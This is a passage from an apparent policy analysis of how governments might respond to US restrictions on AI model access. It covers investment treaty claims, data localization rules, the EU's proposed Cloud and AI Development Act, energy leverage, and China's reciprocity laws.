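- Breach of fair and equitable treatment, which protects an investor's legitimate expectations. The 1952 act was already in force when Wingtech invested, but using an emergency law in peacetime stretches its meaning. Even a misuse of domestic law would have to be blatant or in bad faith to count.
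- Interference with the free transfer of capital, if the order stopped Wingtech from moving machinery or intellectual property abroad.

The treaty contains no security exception. The Netherlands could plead necessity under general international law, but it would have to show that it faced a grave and imminent danger and had no milder way to deal with it.

A government that seized an American data center and ran it would have a much weaker defense against the first claim than the Dutch. Calling the seizure a countermeasure might not help. In 2002 Mexico taxed soft drinks made with corn syrup, and it later argued that it was responding to American breaches of their trade agreement over sugar. Three groups of American companies brought claims. Two tribunals held that countermeasures against another state do not excuse a government from its obligations to that state's companies. The third accepted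 the defense in principle but rejected it on the facts. Mexico had to pay about $170 million in total.

Not every company can bring such a case. The United States has no bilateral investment treaty with Malaysia, India or Brazil, so an American firm there would need to have invested through a subsidiary in a country that has a treaty with the host. Cases also take years, and a state can refuse to pay. Delay hurts the host more than the owner, because the equipment loses value while tribunals usually value property at the time of the taking. In the earlier example, the owner could claim $28 billion for its equipment even if the equipment was worth only $6 billion when the tribunal ruled.

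A company may also sue in its home country's courts. In May 2026 Wingtech sued Nexperia and three of its executives in the Chinese city of Dongguan under China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law. It demanded about 1 billion euros, plus either an end to the Dutch measures or full ownership of Nexperia's main operating company for free (Evertiq's *Wingtech sues Nexperia leadership invoking China's anti-sanctions law* (2026)). By the end of August the court had frozen about $300 million of assets (Yicai Global's *Wingtech Secures Freeze on Dutch Chipmaker Nexperia's China Assets Amid Control Battle* (2026)). On November 11 the Amsterdam court ordered Wingtech to withdraw key parts of the suit. Wingtech says it faces fines of up to 300 million euros if it disobeys the court's orders. It plans to appeal and says the ruling has no effect in China (Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional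 ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026)). Because Chinese and Dutch courts are each enforcing opposite orders in their own countries, neither side has much prospect of a final legal victory.

Governments can also impose sanctions. Since December 2023 the EU has been able to blacklist people who benefit from forced transfers of European companies' Russian subsidiaries. A 1962 US law directs the president to suspend aid to a country that takes American property and does not move toward paying for it. Few of the countries with large data centers depend on American aid, so tariffs and export controls would probably matter more.

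### Pressure without a seizure

A government can hinder a foreign-owned data center's operations without taking ownership of it. It can send fire inspectors, audit the company's taxes, hold spare parts at customs, delay engineers' visas or expansion permits, or reduce the site's electricity supply. In 2017, after the South Korean company Lotte gave up land for an American missile-defense system that Beijing opposed, Chinese authorities closed most of Lotte's supermarkets in China, largely on fire-safety grounds.

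Measures short of a takeover do the host country little harm, and an official can end them with a phone call. New chips keep arriving, local customers keep their service, and the company has a much weaker treaty claim than it would after a takeover. The company also has a reason to complain to its own government about the restriction that started the dispute.

When a host country retaliates by delaying permits, the other side may not notice. Richardson and colleagues found reports of serious setbacks, such as delays or cancellations, in 12 percent of the projects they studied, and the most common causes included political and regulatory problems in the host country. The figure was 30 percent in Malaysia, 27 percent in Ireland and 25 percent in the Netherlands. If nearly a third of a country's projects run into trouble anyway, Washington can infer very little from one more late permit. The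 host has to explain the delay to someone privately, and then it loses some of its deniability.

Chips lose value quickly, which makes them a poor thing to seize but expensive to leave idle. Suppose the owner of the one-gigawatt site has installed its $28 billion of equipment and is waiting for an operating permit. If the same money buys 40 percent more computing power a year later, the equipment loses about $8 billion in value over that year, or roughly $670 million a month, before counting lost sales. A government can impose that cost by delaying the permit, without seizing anything. The threat is strongest when the equipment is already installed and weakens as the company prepares to move it abroad.

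## Data localization and rules that shut out foreign AI

A government can also answer a cut-off by changing the terms on which a foreign company may sell, without touching the company's data centers. The best-known method is data localization, a legal requirement to store or process certain data inside a territory. Rules on who may own or staff a service can go further and exclude the company. Because such measures look like ordinary regulation, a government can adopt them without accusing anyone.

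### Four kinds of rule

Suppose an American developer serves a hospital in Jakarta from machines in Singapore. The hospital sends a patient's notes, the model returns a summary, and the developer keeps a log.

A storage rule would make the developer keep that log in Indonesia. India's central bank imposed such a rule on payment companies in 2018, allowing them to process payments abroad if they delete the foreign copy within a day. In July 2021 the bank barred Mastercard from signing up new customers because it had not complied, and the ban lasted almost eleven months. Storage would cost an AI developer little. A million users who each send 20 two-kilobyte messages a day produce about 15 terabytes of text a year, which fits on one large hard disk. The model would stay in Singapore, so the developer could still cut off the hospital, but the hospital's records would remain in Jakarta.

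Processing rules cost much more, because the developer has to run the model inside the country. Suppose Indonesian demand swings between 20 units of computing power at night and 100 by day, while demand in a country twelve hours away swings the opposite way. One site serving both countries needs 120 units at any hour, but separate sites need 100 each, so the rule raises the developer's spending on chips by two-thirds. The rule also puts a copy of the weights within the Indonesian government's reach. A cautious developer might offer only an older model there, or leave.

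Some laws let data go abroad only under certain conditions. The EU's data protection law allows transfers of personal data to countries whose privacy rules the European Commission has judged adequate, or under contracts with equivalent safeguards. In June 2025 Berlin's data protection commissioner reported the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek to Apple and Google, arguing that it unlawfully sent Germans' data to China. A developer that uses local servers may still break such a law if engineers abroad read logs to fix a fault, or if it trains its next model on users' conversations.

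Some countries set conditions on a provider's ownership and staffing, which a foreign company cannot meet by buying more servers. To earn France's top cloud security label, a provider must keep each non-European shareholder below 24 percent and all non-European shareholders together below 39 percent. China requires foreign cloud companies to work through licensed local operators, so the Chinese company Sinnet runs Amazon's Beijing data centers. An American developer facing such a rule must license its technology to a local firm or give up the market.

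### American law follows the operator

Storing data locally does not keep it out of reach of American courts if an American company controls it. In 2013 US prosecutors demanded emails that Microsoft held in Dublin. Microsoft refused and won on appeal in 2016. While the Supreme Court was considering the case, Congress passed the CLOUD Act of 2018, which requires providers under US jurisdiction to hand over data in their "possession, custody, or control" wherever they store it. Prosecutors still need a warrant to get the contents of messages.

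A company can ask the court to cancel such an order if the customer is a foreigner living abroad and compliance would break the law of a country that has signed an agreement with the United States under the act, as Britain and Australia have. In June 2025 a French Senate committee asked Microsoft's head of legal affairs in France to guarantee that the company would never pass French citizens' data to the US government without French approval. He said he could not, but that it had never happened. Chatham House describes this legal exposure as a growing reason for middle powers to seek cloud services and models outside American jurisdiction.

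Customers can protect stored files by encrypting them and keeping the keys themselves, but a model normally has to process a prompt unencrypted to answer it. Some newer chips can hide data from the operator during processing, though the customer then has to trust the chipmaker and the software supplier.

The problem affects even projects that governments present as sovereign. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, a database of government-backed AI projects, lists Abu Dhabi's $3.54 billion sovereign AI cloud as one of its larger entries. The cloud's backers emphasize that sensitive government data will not leave the emirate. But Oracle, an American company, operates the cloud, so a US court could probably order the company to produce data it controls there.

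The CLOUD Act concerns access to data. The US government would use export controls or sanctions to stop the service itself, and those also apply to Oracle.

### The EU's four levels

The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), a bill proposed on June 3, is the most detailed attempt to deal with both risks. According to the Commission, three non-EU companies control over 70 percent of Europe's cloud market, while EU providers' share fell from 29 percent in 2017 to 15 percent in 2022 and has not recovered.

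The bill would sort cloud services for public bodies into four levels:

| Level | Data, machines and staff | Provider under foreign control | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Machines and customer data in the EU | Can qualify, unless its home state demands early reports of software flaws | Own declaration |
| 2 | Staff in the EU as well | Can qualify if it shows that its home state cannot read the data, interrupt the service or impose sanctions through it | Independent audit |
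| 3 | Staff must be EU citizens | Cannot qualify unless the Commission has approved its home state | Independent audit |
| 4 | Staff must be EU citizens | Cannot qualify, and no foreign state or company may control the software | Independent audit |

Every two years, governments would have to identify the public services that matter for public order, such as hospitals, power grids, courts and defense, and assign each of them to level 2, 3 or 4. Everything else in the public sector would need level 1. Private companies could make similar assessments voluntarily, and the Commission could later make them mandatory in critical sectors.

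The level 1 condition on software flaws probably excludes Chinese companies, although the bill never names China. Since 2021, China has required makers of network products to report vulnerabilities to its industry ministry within 48 hours. A Chinese-controlled cloud company would therefore struggle to qualify for any public contract in the EU.

American companies can meet level 1 fairly easily because they already run European data centers through European subsidiaries. It is much less certain that they can meet level 2. A strict reading requires them to prevent access that the CLOUD Act obliges them to give. They must also show that their home state cannot make them carry out sanctions or similar measures that European law does not accept. An American company that received an order like the one Anthropic got in June could not meet this condition unless its European subsidiary could lawfully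 refuse. Whether American companies qualify therefore depends largely on how much proof auditors demand, and providers would choose and pay their own auditors.

Level 4 is the strictest. A provider must show that no foreign state or company has effective control over its software, including decisions about updates and security fixes. S3NS, which the French defense group Thales controls, sells Google's cloud technology from French data centers. It might qualify for level 3, but Google's control over the software would be a problem at level 4. The European Commission's criteria leave out hardware, so a level 4 provider may buy Nvidia chips. But Nvidia also writes the drivers and much of the programming software for those chips, so on a plain reading, a European AI cloud that runs on them could fail level 4. The Commission would have to review the criteria at least every 18 months, so it may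 soften this requirement.

### Approval for friendly countries

At level 3 the Commission could admit providers from countries that meet six conditions. The EU must have found the country's privacy protection adequate. The country must not give itself access to data in conflict with EU rules, or have the power to make providers interrupt service or enforce sanctions that Europe does not accept. It must also not withhold state-of-the-art technology, and it must keep its own market open to European cloud companies and give them equivalent access to public contracts. If the country stops meeting these conditions, the Commission must suspend, change or withdraw its approval.

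This is reciprocity in both directions, because a country gains access by keeping its technology and market open and loses it by closing either. The June order shows that the United States would currently fail. Taken literally, though, the condition on sanctions would also exclude many friendly countries. Britain and Japan, for example, require their companies to obey national sanctions, which do not always match the EU's. The Commission would have to interpret the condition loosely to admit them, and Washington might then ask why it had not received the same treatment.

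### How much the bill would shut out

*The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) reports that only around 10 percent of cloud contracts would carry a strong sovereignty standard, and the rest would be open to all suppliers. If American companies hold 70 percent of the contracts under the strong standard, the same share they hold of the wider market, they could lose about 7 percent of all cloud contracts. Cristina Caffarra, an economist who leads a campaign for European technology, called the package "very feeble" and argued that the Commission had weakened it under pressure from Washington.

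Public bodies could also ignore the levels when no adequate alternative exists, when a recent tender drew no suitable bids, or when the cost would be disproportionate. The law firm Eubelius notes that the bill gives no figure for disproportionate cost, whereas a related EU proposal presumes that anything over 25 percent is disproportionate. The exemption for missing alternatives matters most for frontier models, because Europe's best-known developer, Mistral, trails its American rivals. A ministry that needs the strongest model for finding security flaws could argue that only an American one is adequate. The rule would then leave Europe exposed to a loss of access where it has the fewest substitutes, although applying it strictly would mean that Europe cut off its own access.

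*The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (Irion and Warso, 2026) concludes that the bill is more likely to preserve the status quo than to change it. That seems right for most purchases, but the bill could still have a large effect on the few services at levels 3 and 4.

The bill is still far from becoming law. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board's *Impact assessment / Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) records that the board, which checks the Commission's cost estimates, gave the assessment a negative opinion before letting it proceed. It asked the Commission to add the cost of switching providers to its summary of costs and benefits. Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, must both approve the text, and on November 18 the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) still described it as a proposal. If they agreed during 2027,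 the first risk assessments would fall due in 2028 and public bodies would then have up to a year to switch providers, which is too long a wait for a state that has just lost access to a model.

### What foreign technology remains

Governments that set out to build their own AI usually still include foreign suppliers. CNAS tracked 184 projects outside the United States and China up to June 2026. About 70 percent of projects had a foreign partner in its April edition, and 63 percent did in its August update. In August, four-fifths of the projects with a foreign partner, or about half of all projects, involved an American company. Roughly half of the new projects since January had no disclosed foreign partner, so governments may be moving away from foreign partners or disclosing fewer of them.

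Nvidia supplies chips to 45 percent of the infrastructure projects. Of the 25 model projects that disclose which existing model they started from, 14 used Llama, from the American company Meta. CNAS concludes that national data centers shift a country's dependence on the United States from cloud services to hardware without ending it. That can still be an improvement for a government worried about a sudden cut-off, since chips it owns keep running.

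Lawfare's *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft* (2026) explains that the Trump administration promotes "sovereign AI" built on American technology, in which partners decide how to use the systems while the United States keeps control over the underlying chips, frontier models and cloud services.

### What localization costs

Most estimates of the cost of data localization come from trade models. In 2014 economists at ECIPE, a Brussels think tank that favors free trade, estimated that data rules governments had passed or proposed would lower GDP by 0.1 percent in India, 0.4 percent in the EU, 1.1 percent in China and 1.7 percent in Vietnam. In 2025 the OECD and the WTO estimated that if every country completely closed its borders to data, world GDP would fall by 4.5 percent and exports by 8.5 percent. In their model, abolishing all rules on data flows would also lower GDP by nearly 1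 percent, because people would trust online services less.

These figures are rough because they depend on how researchers turn legal texts into trade costs, and because the ECIPE study predates frontier AI, which needs far more computing per user than the services the study modeled. They also leave out the benefit that matters here, protection against losing a service without warning.

A government can think of excluding foreign AI as insurance against a sudden cut-off. Suppose that replacing an American supplier that holds half the market raises the cost of AI by 41 percent, as in the earlier formula with an elasticity of 3, and that switching removes the risk of a cut-off entirely. If a cut-off would cost a hospital network 20 times its annual AI budget in canceled operations and emergency work, switching is worthwhile when the chance of a cut-off is above about 2 percent a year. For a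 translation office that would lose only half its annual AI budget, the chance would have to exceed 82 percent. These numbers are illustrative, but they support the EU's decision to apply strict rules to a few critical services. A general ban would also raise costs for translation offices, which would lose much less in a cut-off.

A broad ban could still be worthwhile if guaranteed customers helped local suppliers catch up. But a government can get the same result by buying from those suppliers directly, which lets taxpayers see the cost.

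### When a rule followed a foreign restriction

In May 2019 the United States put Huawei on the Entity List. Within ten days China's internet regulator published draft rules for reviewing technology purchases by operators of critical infrastructure. Reviewers would consider the risk that politics, diplomacy or trade disputes might interrupt supply. The rules took effect in 2020. In May 2023, seven months after the United States tightened its chip controls, the regulator used its review powers to bar critical infrastructure operators from buying memory chips from the American company Micron. It cited serious security problems but gave no details.

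Micron estimated that the ban put a low-double-digit percentage of its worldwide revenue at risk. Micron was a good target for China because Chinese buyers could turn to Samsung, SK Hynix or domestic suppliers. The ban did not win back what China had lost, and Washington tightened the chip controls again that October, but the ban probably helped Chinese memory makers.

Russia's response to the 2022 sanctions gave it much less leverage. On March 30 of that year, President Putin barred state buyers from purchasing foreign software for critical infrastructure without permission, and banned its use there from 2025. Microsoft, Oracle and SAP had already suspended new sales in Russia, so the decree took little business from them. It makes more sense as a hedge against the risk that foreign suppliers would stop updating the software Russia still used.

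### Reading the motive

The EU bill cannot be retaliation for the June order, because the Commission proposed it nine days earlier. Mario Draghi had recommended such a law in his 2024 report on European competitiveness. *'Effective control' concept for cloud sovereignty eyed by EU Commission* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that by September 2025 officials were already considering a test of "effective European control" for cloud providers. The EU has a separate law for retaliating against economic pressure, the Anti-Coercion Instrument, which it did not use.

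European politicians reacted to the order itself mainly by calling for more hedging. Within three days, the French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) urged Europe to build computing power, attract engineers and develop its own frontier models. It proposed no penalty for the United States.

However, timing can only rule retaliation out, not prove it. A rule that follows a restriction may have been in preparation for years, as would have been the case with the EU bill if the Commission had published it two weeks later. Washington would learn more from the bill's contents. Levels 3 and 4 apply to services whose sudden loss would be dangerous, which fits hedging. Another part of the bill directs public buyers of innovative cloud and AI services to give credit for European-made hardware and software, though this may not decide the contract. That looks more like help for local industry.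 Members of the European Parliament openly want both, arguing that the law should increase Europe's control over essential technologies and help its companies compete, according to Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026).

The affected state should also look at who else the rule excludes and whether it offers a way to regain access. China's ban applied to one American company but not to its South Korean rivals, which is hard to explain as a general security measure. If a rule covers every foreign supplier, including those from countries that have never cut anyone off, the motive is more likely to be protection or hedging than retaliation. Retaliation must make clear what the other side has to change, and explicit conditions for regaining access, like the EU's conditions for approval, do that.

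Washington could test the EU's motive by offering a binding agreement not to interrupt services to European hospitals, power grids and ministries. If the Commission then relaxed the rules for American providers, fear of a cut-off was probably the main reason for them. If it instead asked for more American contracts for European companies, commercial motives probably mattered more. The test works best before the first public bodies switch to European suppliers, because suppliers that have won those contracts will lobby to keep the rules whatever Washington promises.

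## Electricity, oil and gas as leverage

A government without AI technology worth withholding may still have energy that the other side needs. It can cut power to a foreign-owned data center on its territory, which leaves a company with an investment it can't use. It can also stop selling oil, gas or electricity to the state that imposed the restriction, which raises costs for that whole country. Many states can do only one of these. Ireland hosts large American data centers but exports almost no energy. Norway exports a great deal of gas, but nearly all of it goes to countries that have not restricted AI.

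### Cutting power to a data center

In most countries a regulator sets or approves electricity prices, a utility sells the power, and a grid operator decides who may connect and whose supply to reduce in a shortage. A minister may not be able to give these bodies orders. EU law requires independent regulators and equal treatment of customers, so a European government would struggle to arrange a punitive cut. Where the state owns the utility, a minister may be able to arrange one informally. Governments can also create new powers quickly. In March 2025 Ontario's Ministry of Energy and Electrification (2025) needed only a new regulation and a letter to the grid operator to put a surcharge on power exports, adjustable "at any time and to any level". A province could put a similar surcharge on a class of domestic customers.

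Raising the price of electricity would hardly hurt an AI company. A one-gigawatt data center that runs all year uses 8.76 terawatt-hours. At $50 per megawatt-hour, that electricity costs about $440 million, roughly 1 percent of the $40 billion price of the example site in the discussion of seizures. A 25 percent surcharge would add about $110 million a year. The chips at that site lose about $8 billion in value in their first year whether they run or not, so the surcharge would cost the owner about as much as leaving the chips idle for five days.

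| Measure against a one-gigawatt site | Cost to the owner | Power supplier's income |
|---|---|---|
| 25 percent surcharge for a year | $110 million | Up $110 million |
| Doubled price for a year | $440 million | Up $440 million |
| One-tenth less power for a year | Up to $800 million | Down $44 million |
| No power for a month | $670 million | Down $37 million |

The costs in the last two rows are the value the chips lose while idle. A 10 percent reduction would probably cost less than $800 million, because chips do more work per unit of energy when they run a little slower. During a complete outage, the owner loses about $18 for every dollar the supplier forgoes. To do as much damage by raising the price, the host would have to charge about $960 per MWh, about 19 times the normal rate.

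The host can also restore power within hours, which would help it defend an outage as a reversible countermeasure.

A data center's owner has some protection if the host country cuts off its electricity. Data centers usually have diesel generators with fuel for a day or more. Some operators install their own gas turbines, so the host would have to cut off the gas instead. If the owner has spare machines elsewhere, it can move its American customers' requests to another country in minutes, and the host's own hospitals and banks may get the worst service.

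Refusing to connect a new site hurts the owner much less, because the owner can install the chips elsewhere if enough power is available there. According to CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil*, data centers used 4.4 percent of US electricity in 2023, a share that could triple by 2028, and permitting delays and overloaded grids are pushing companies to build abroad. Several attractive host countries could slow American AI companies by refusing connections together, but a single country that refused would mostly send the investment to its neighbors.

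Cutting a data centre's power, like seizing the site, does not give the host country a working model. Alberta wants to use its natural gas to power data centres, but *Anthropic's AI shutdown and the risk to Canada's data centres* points out that the province cannot promise investors that Washington will let the models keep running. Graeme Harrison, a Calgary investor in AI infrastructure, expects the June order to discourage gigawatt-scale training sites outside the United States, because Washington could ban the use of models trained there. If he is right, American restrictions will also leave other countries with fewer large sites to threaten.

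### Oil in 1973 and gas in 2022

In October 1973 Arab oil producers cut output and embargoed the United States and the Netherlands over their support for Israel in its war with Egypt and Syria. The price of oil rose from about $3 a barrel to nearly $12 by January. The producers lifted the embargo on the United States in March 1974, and American support for Israel continued. They had more success with governments that relied more heavily on their oil. Within weeks the European Community and Japan issued statements closer to the Arab position.

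In a podcast from Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy, the energy scholars Jason Bordoff and Meghan O'Sullivan describe how slow growth and a shift away from oil hurt the exporters after the oil embargo, while importers began to cooperate. OPEC, the exporters' cartel, supplied more than half of the world's oil at the time of the embargo and 27 percent in 1985. O'Sullivan says energy works as a weapon when the market is tight and supply is concentrated.

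Russia supplied around 40 percent of the EU's pipeline gas in 2021. After invading Ukraine in 2022, it reduced deliveries in stages, and at the end of August it stopped the main pipeline to Germany. European gas prices briefly passed €300 per MWh, more than ten times their normal level. Bordoff partly credits liquefied natural gas (LNG) with getting Europe through the cuts. LNG moves by ship, so European buyers could outbid others for cargoes from anywhere. The EU also cut its gas demand by over 20 percent between 2021 and 2024, according to LNG Industry's *EU risks new energy dependence*.

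European governments kept their sanctions and went on arming Ukraine. Russia's share of the EU's pipeline gas had fallen to about 6 percent by 2025, according to the Council of the EU's *Where does the EU's gas come from*, and in January 2026 the Council adopted a ban on both Russian pipeline gas and liquefied natural gas (LNG). Gazprom, the Russian state gas company, lost nearly $7 billion in 2023, its first annual loss in more than two decades. But even a determined customer can need years to stop buying, and Europe's imports of Russian LNG reached a quarterly record in early 2026, according to IEEFA (2026), a research institute that follows energy finance.

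### The Strait of Hormuz in 2026

After the United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026, Iran almost completely closed the Strait of Hormuz, the sea route out of the Persian Gulf. The IEA's *How global oil supplies have readjusted to help fill the huge gap* (2026) calls this the largest energy supply disruption in history. Oil flows through the strait fell from about 20 million barrels a day to an average of 2.7 million between March and May. In early April the main North Sea oil price reached a record $144 a barrel, more than double its pre-war level.

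Importers did better than those numbers suggest. The IEA had expected supply to exceed demand by 3.7 million barrels a day in 2026, and oil in storage had reached 8.2 billion barrels. IEA members released 400 million barrels from emergency stocks. China, which had stockpiled heavily, cut its crude imports by 4.6 million barrels a day, or 40 percent. Saudi Arabia sent more oil by pipeline to the Red Sea, and American oil exports reached a record 13.1 million barrels a day in May, nearly a quarter more than a year earlier.

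Iran won a concession by closing the Strait of Hormuz. In June the United States agreed to lift its naval blockade and Iran agreed to reopen the route, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *IEA Sees Gradual Hormuz Recovery Tipping Into Significant 2027 Surplus* (2026). The truce collapsed in early July and the blockade returned, according to Strategic Energy Map's *Energy infrastructure news* (2026). Iran was also fighting a war, so the effect of the closure cannot be separated from everything else. By October, Gulf oil exports were 26 percent below their pre-war level, and the IEA expected the world market to return to surplus by the end of the year. *Gulf Oil Exports Recover as Hormuz Shipping Struggles* (Schuler, 2026) adds that ship traffic in the strait was still down about 65 percent.

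Governments are unlikely to attack tankers over an AI model, but in this episode it took the loss of more than 14 million barrels a day of production to double the oil price. An exporter that withheld 1 million barrels a day in a dispute over AI would have removed barely a quarter of the surplus that the IEA had forecast before the war.

### Canada's threats and what it did

Ontario's electricity surcharge is the closest precedent for a dispute between allies. On March 10, 2025, the province responded to US tariffs by adding C$10 per MWh to the price of electricity it sold to New York, Michigan and Minnesota, about 25 percent of the electricity's average value. Ontario had exported over 12 TWh to the three states in 2023, enough for 1.5 million homes and businesses. At that volume, the surcharge would have raised C$120 million a year, or about C$80 per home or business.

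President Trump answered by threatening to double new tariffs on Canadian steel and aluminum to 50 percent. On March 11, after a call with Commerce Secretary Lutnick, Ontario's premier, Doug Ford, suspended the surcharge. Fortnam (2025), in *Ontario backs off electricity surcharge after Trump says he’ll double tariffs*, reports that the White House then kept the metal tariffs at the original 25 percent. Suspending the surcharge therefore removed only the threat it had provoked. The grid operator, IESO (2025), left the rule in place with the charge set at zero, which would let a minister restore the charge with a letter.

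Ford wanted to use electricity as leverage again in August 2026, when Ottawa walked away from trade talks and Trump promised much worse tariffs. His list of possible measures also included oil, uranium, potash and critical minerals, according to *Ford’s threat to cut power to U.S. amid trade war, explained* (Syed, 2026). The federal government instead chose a tariff package worth about $20 billion and left electricity alone. Ford's threat had limited force, because Americans would not suddenly lose power if he carried it out, according to experts cited in *Could Canada leave US cities in the dark* (Goldin, 2026). Trump also hinted that he could disrupt energy supplies to Canada. Canada sells far more energy than it buys, but Krugel (2026) points out in *U.S. could inflict pain on Canada through energy trade* that some Canadian regions would suffer badly.

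Oil would be a much stronger threat than electricity. Canada sends the United States an average of 4.2 million barrels a day, according to DTN's *Canada to Cut Reliance on US Trade Ties* (2025). Many American refineries rely on it. But Canada sells over 95 percent of its energy exports to the United States and has few pipelines or ports to send oil elsewhere. At an illustrative $70 a barrel, a two-week halt would cost Canadian producers about $4.1 billion in sales, slightly more than regaining AI access was worth in the earlier example. They could sell some of that oil later, but retaliation would still need an implausibly high chance of success to pay for itself. *Carney says he won't use Canadian energy as leverage* (Smith, 2026) quotes the energy expert Heather Exner-Pirot, who thinks a halt "would be as economically painful for us as for them."

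Prime Minister Mark Carney gave another reason for caution in July 2026, when Canada faced a threat of additional 50 percent tariffs. He argued that customers trust Canada and that a supplier of something vital should think very hard before withholding it. BNN Bloomberg's *Being a reliable supplier is important* (2026) notes that he did not rule out withholding supply. An exporter that cuts off its customers may lose some of them for good.

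If Canada would not use energy to fight tariffs on its main industries, it is unlikely to use it to regain access to a hosted model. Its reaction to the June order fits this. Fortune's *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI* (2026) reports that Carney called the cut-off a lesson in the danger of relying on a few American providers, which is an argument for hedging rather than retaliating.

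### Who else could try it

Norway supplied 86 billion cubic meters of gas to the EU by pipeline in 2025, more than half of the EU's pipeline imports, according to Rigzone's *LNG Made Up 45 Percent of EU Gas Imports in 2025*. If Norway held some back to protest an American restriction, the shortage would fall on European neighbors that had lost access to the same AI models. American LNG companies would then sell more gas to Europe at higher prices, so Norway would give up sales and enrich the country it meant to punish.

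The Gulf states can raise costs for American voters more easily, because oil trades on a world market and a cut in output raises American gasoline prices too. But higher prices would bring American oil companies more income, and the Gulf governments want American chips and military protection. They also lost months of exports in 2026, so they have little reason to cut exports voluntarily.

The EU buys a lot of energy from the United States and sells it hardly any. In 2025 the United States supplied 58 percent of the EU's 146 bcm of LNG imports, according to *Analysis of the European LNG market developments* (2026) by ACER, the EU's agency for energy regulators. That is about 85 bcm, which is almost as much as Norway sends by pipeline and, by ACER's estimate, about a quarter of all the gas the EU uses. IEEFA expects the United States to become the EU's largest gas supplier in 2026. In replacing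 Russian gas, Europe has therefore given Washington a possible way to respond to any European penalty over AI. *New Policy Brief on EU's Growing US Gas Dependence*, from the Norwegian Institute of International Affairs (NUPI), notes that the 2025 US security strategy openly presents energy exports as an instrument of power. If Washington withheld gas, American exporters would lose sales and Europe would look for other suppliers, so the arguments against a Canadian oil embargo apply to Washington as well.

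If Beijing restricted access to its own models, China would be a better target for an oil cutoff than the United States, because it buys most of its oil abroad. But its stockpile gives it time. In 2026 it got through three months of much lower imports, and most governments would not want to give up oil revenue for that long over an AI model.

### Can energy still be a middle power's best card?

Chatham House argues that energy may give middle powers their "highest potential leverage in developing sovereign AI systems", since a shortage of electricity could be the main limit on AI by 2030, even for the United States. The argument is about building AI and attracting partners, and it would be much less convincing as advice on retaliation. A country with spare electricity has something that AI companies want and cannot easily import, whereas an oil exporter that punishes Washington is withholding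 a product that American companies also sell.

O'Sullivan expects American shale production to level off and cites an IEA projection that OPEC's market share could return to about 40 percent by 2050. That would make an oil embargo more dangerous, but decades from now. More American oil and gas also does little to relieve AI's most important shortage, which is of power plants and grid connections. Canadian electricity could help only a little, since the 12 TWh that Ontario exported in 2023 would run less than 1.5 gigawatts of data centers all year.

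Canada is trying to sell its energy to the AI industry. DeSmog's *Carney Government Wants To ‘Provide’ the Fossil Fuels for Trump’s AI Strategy* (2026) reports that Canada has offered natural gas for American data centers and that its energy minister calls energy the country's "strongest card" in trade talks. Before signing a deal, an exporter could ask, for example, for guaranteed access to hosted models for its hospitals and ministries. Washington would probably resist binding itself, and a company cannot promise to disobey an export order. But a power contract could let the supplying country end a discount or reduce supply if the service stopped. The company would then know in advance what it would lose from a cut-off, and could make that case to its own government before any order arrived.

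## Reciprocal limits on models, minerals and chip equipment

China can answer an American AI restriction more directly than an energy exporter can, because it can withhold things the AI industry needs. It makes frontier models, refines most of the world's rare earths and produces nearly all of the world's gallium, a metal used in some chips. It has tried to use these as leverage against the United States, with very uneven results.

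### What Chinese law allows

Five Chinese laws let the government respond when another state restricts dealings with China.

| Law | In force | Trigger | Permitted response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export Control Law | December 2020 | Another country abuses export controls and endangers China's security and interests | Reciprocal measures against that country |
| Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law | June 2021 | A foreign state discriminates against Chinese citizens or organizations, or interferes in China's internal affairs | Visa refusals, asset freezes and bans on dealing with the people and organizations involved |
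| Data Security Law | September 2021 | Discriminatory limits on trade or investment in data, or in technology for developing and using data | Reciprocal measures |
| Personal Information Protection Law | November 2021 | Discriminatory measures concerning the protection of personal information | Reciprocal measures |
| Foreign Trade Law, as revised | March 2026 | Discriminatory trade measures, or foreign companies that harm China's security or development interests | Reciprocal measures, and trade bans on the companies |

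The clause in the Data Security Law fits AI most closely. It covers restrictions on trade in technology for using data, so Beijing could invoke it if an American order stopped Chinese companies from using a model. The reciprocity clauses set no limit on the response and allow action according to "actual circumstances", so officials do not have to match the original measure. They also do not have to show that the other state broke international law, as they would to justify a countermeasure. But these clauses are domestic law, so they cannot excuse a response that breaches a trade treaty.

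The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law is also a Chinese counterpart to the EU's blocking statute. It forbids organizations to help carry out discriminatory foreign measures and lets Chinese companies sue those that do. Wingtech used it to sue Nexperia in Dongguan. A data center operator in Johor that turned away a Chinese customer to comply with the November rule could face a similar suit, though the threat would matter mainly to operators with property or customers in China.

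Beijing has sometimes invoked reciprocity openly. In March 2025 it put tariffs of up to 100 percent on Canadian farm products after an "anti-discrimination" investigation of Canada's tariffs on Chinese electric cars and metals. It opened a similar investigation of American chip measures that September, the day before trade talks in Madrid. But it usually justifies its strongest measures on national security grounds and applies them to every country. That makes them easier to defend under trade law, but leaves the target to work out what would end them.

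China came closest to matching US restrictions in August 2026, after the US telecommunications regulator restricted Chinese drones, testing laboratories and other products. China Daily's *Measures unveiled to counter US curbs* (2026) reports that China tightened controls on drone exports to the United States and suspended factory inspections by American certification agencies. China also barred six American entities from dealings in the country and opened a security review of imported printers and copiers. The commerce ministry called the package "overall restrained". A trade truce was in force at the time, so a truce evidently does not stop China from retaliating on a small scale.

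### The rare earth exchange of 2025

China's first attempt to answer chip controls with a minerals ban failed. On December 2, 2024, the United States extended its controls to high-bandwidth memory and added about 140 companies to the Entity List. The next day China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. China makes 99 percent of the world's primary low-purity gallium, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026). But the ban covered only the United States, and American buyers got antimony through Thailand and Mexico instead. The United States did not relax its controls, and six weeks later it issued the Diffusion framework.

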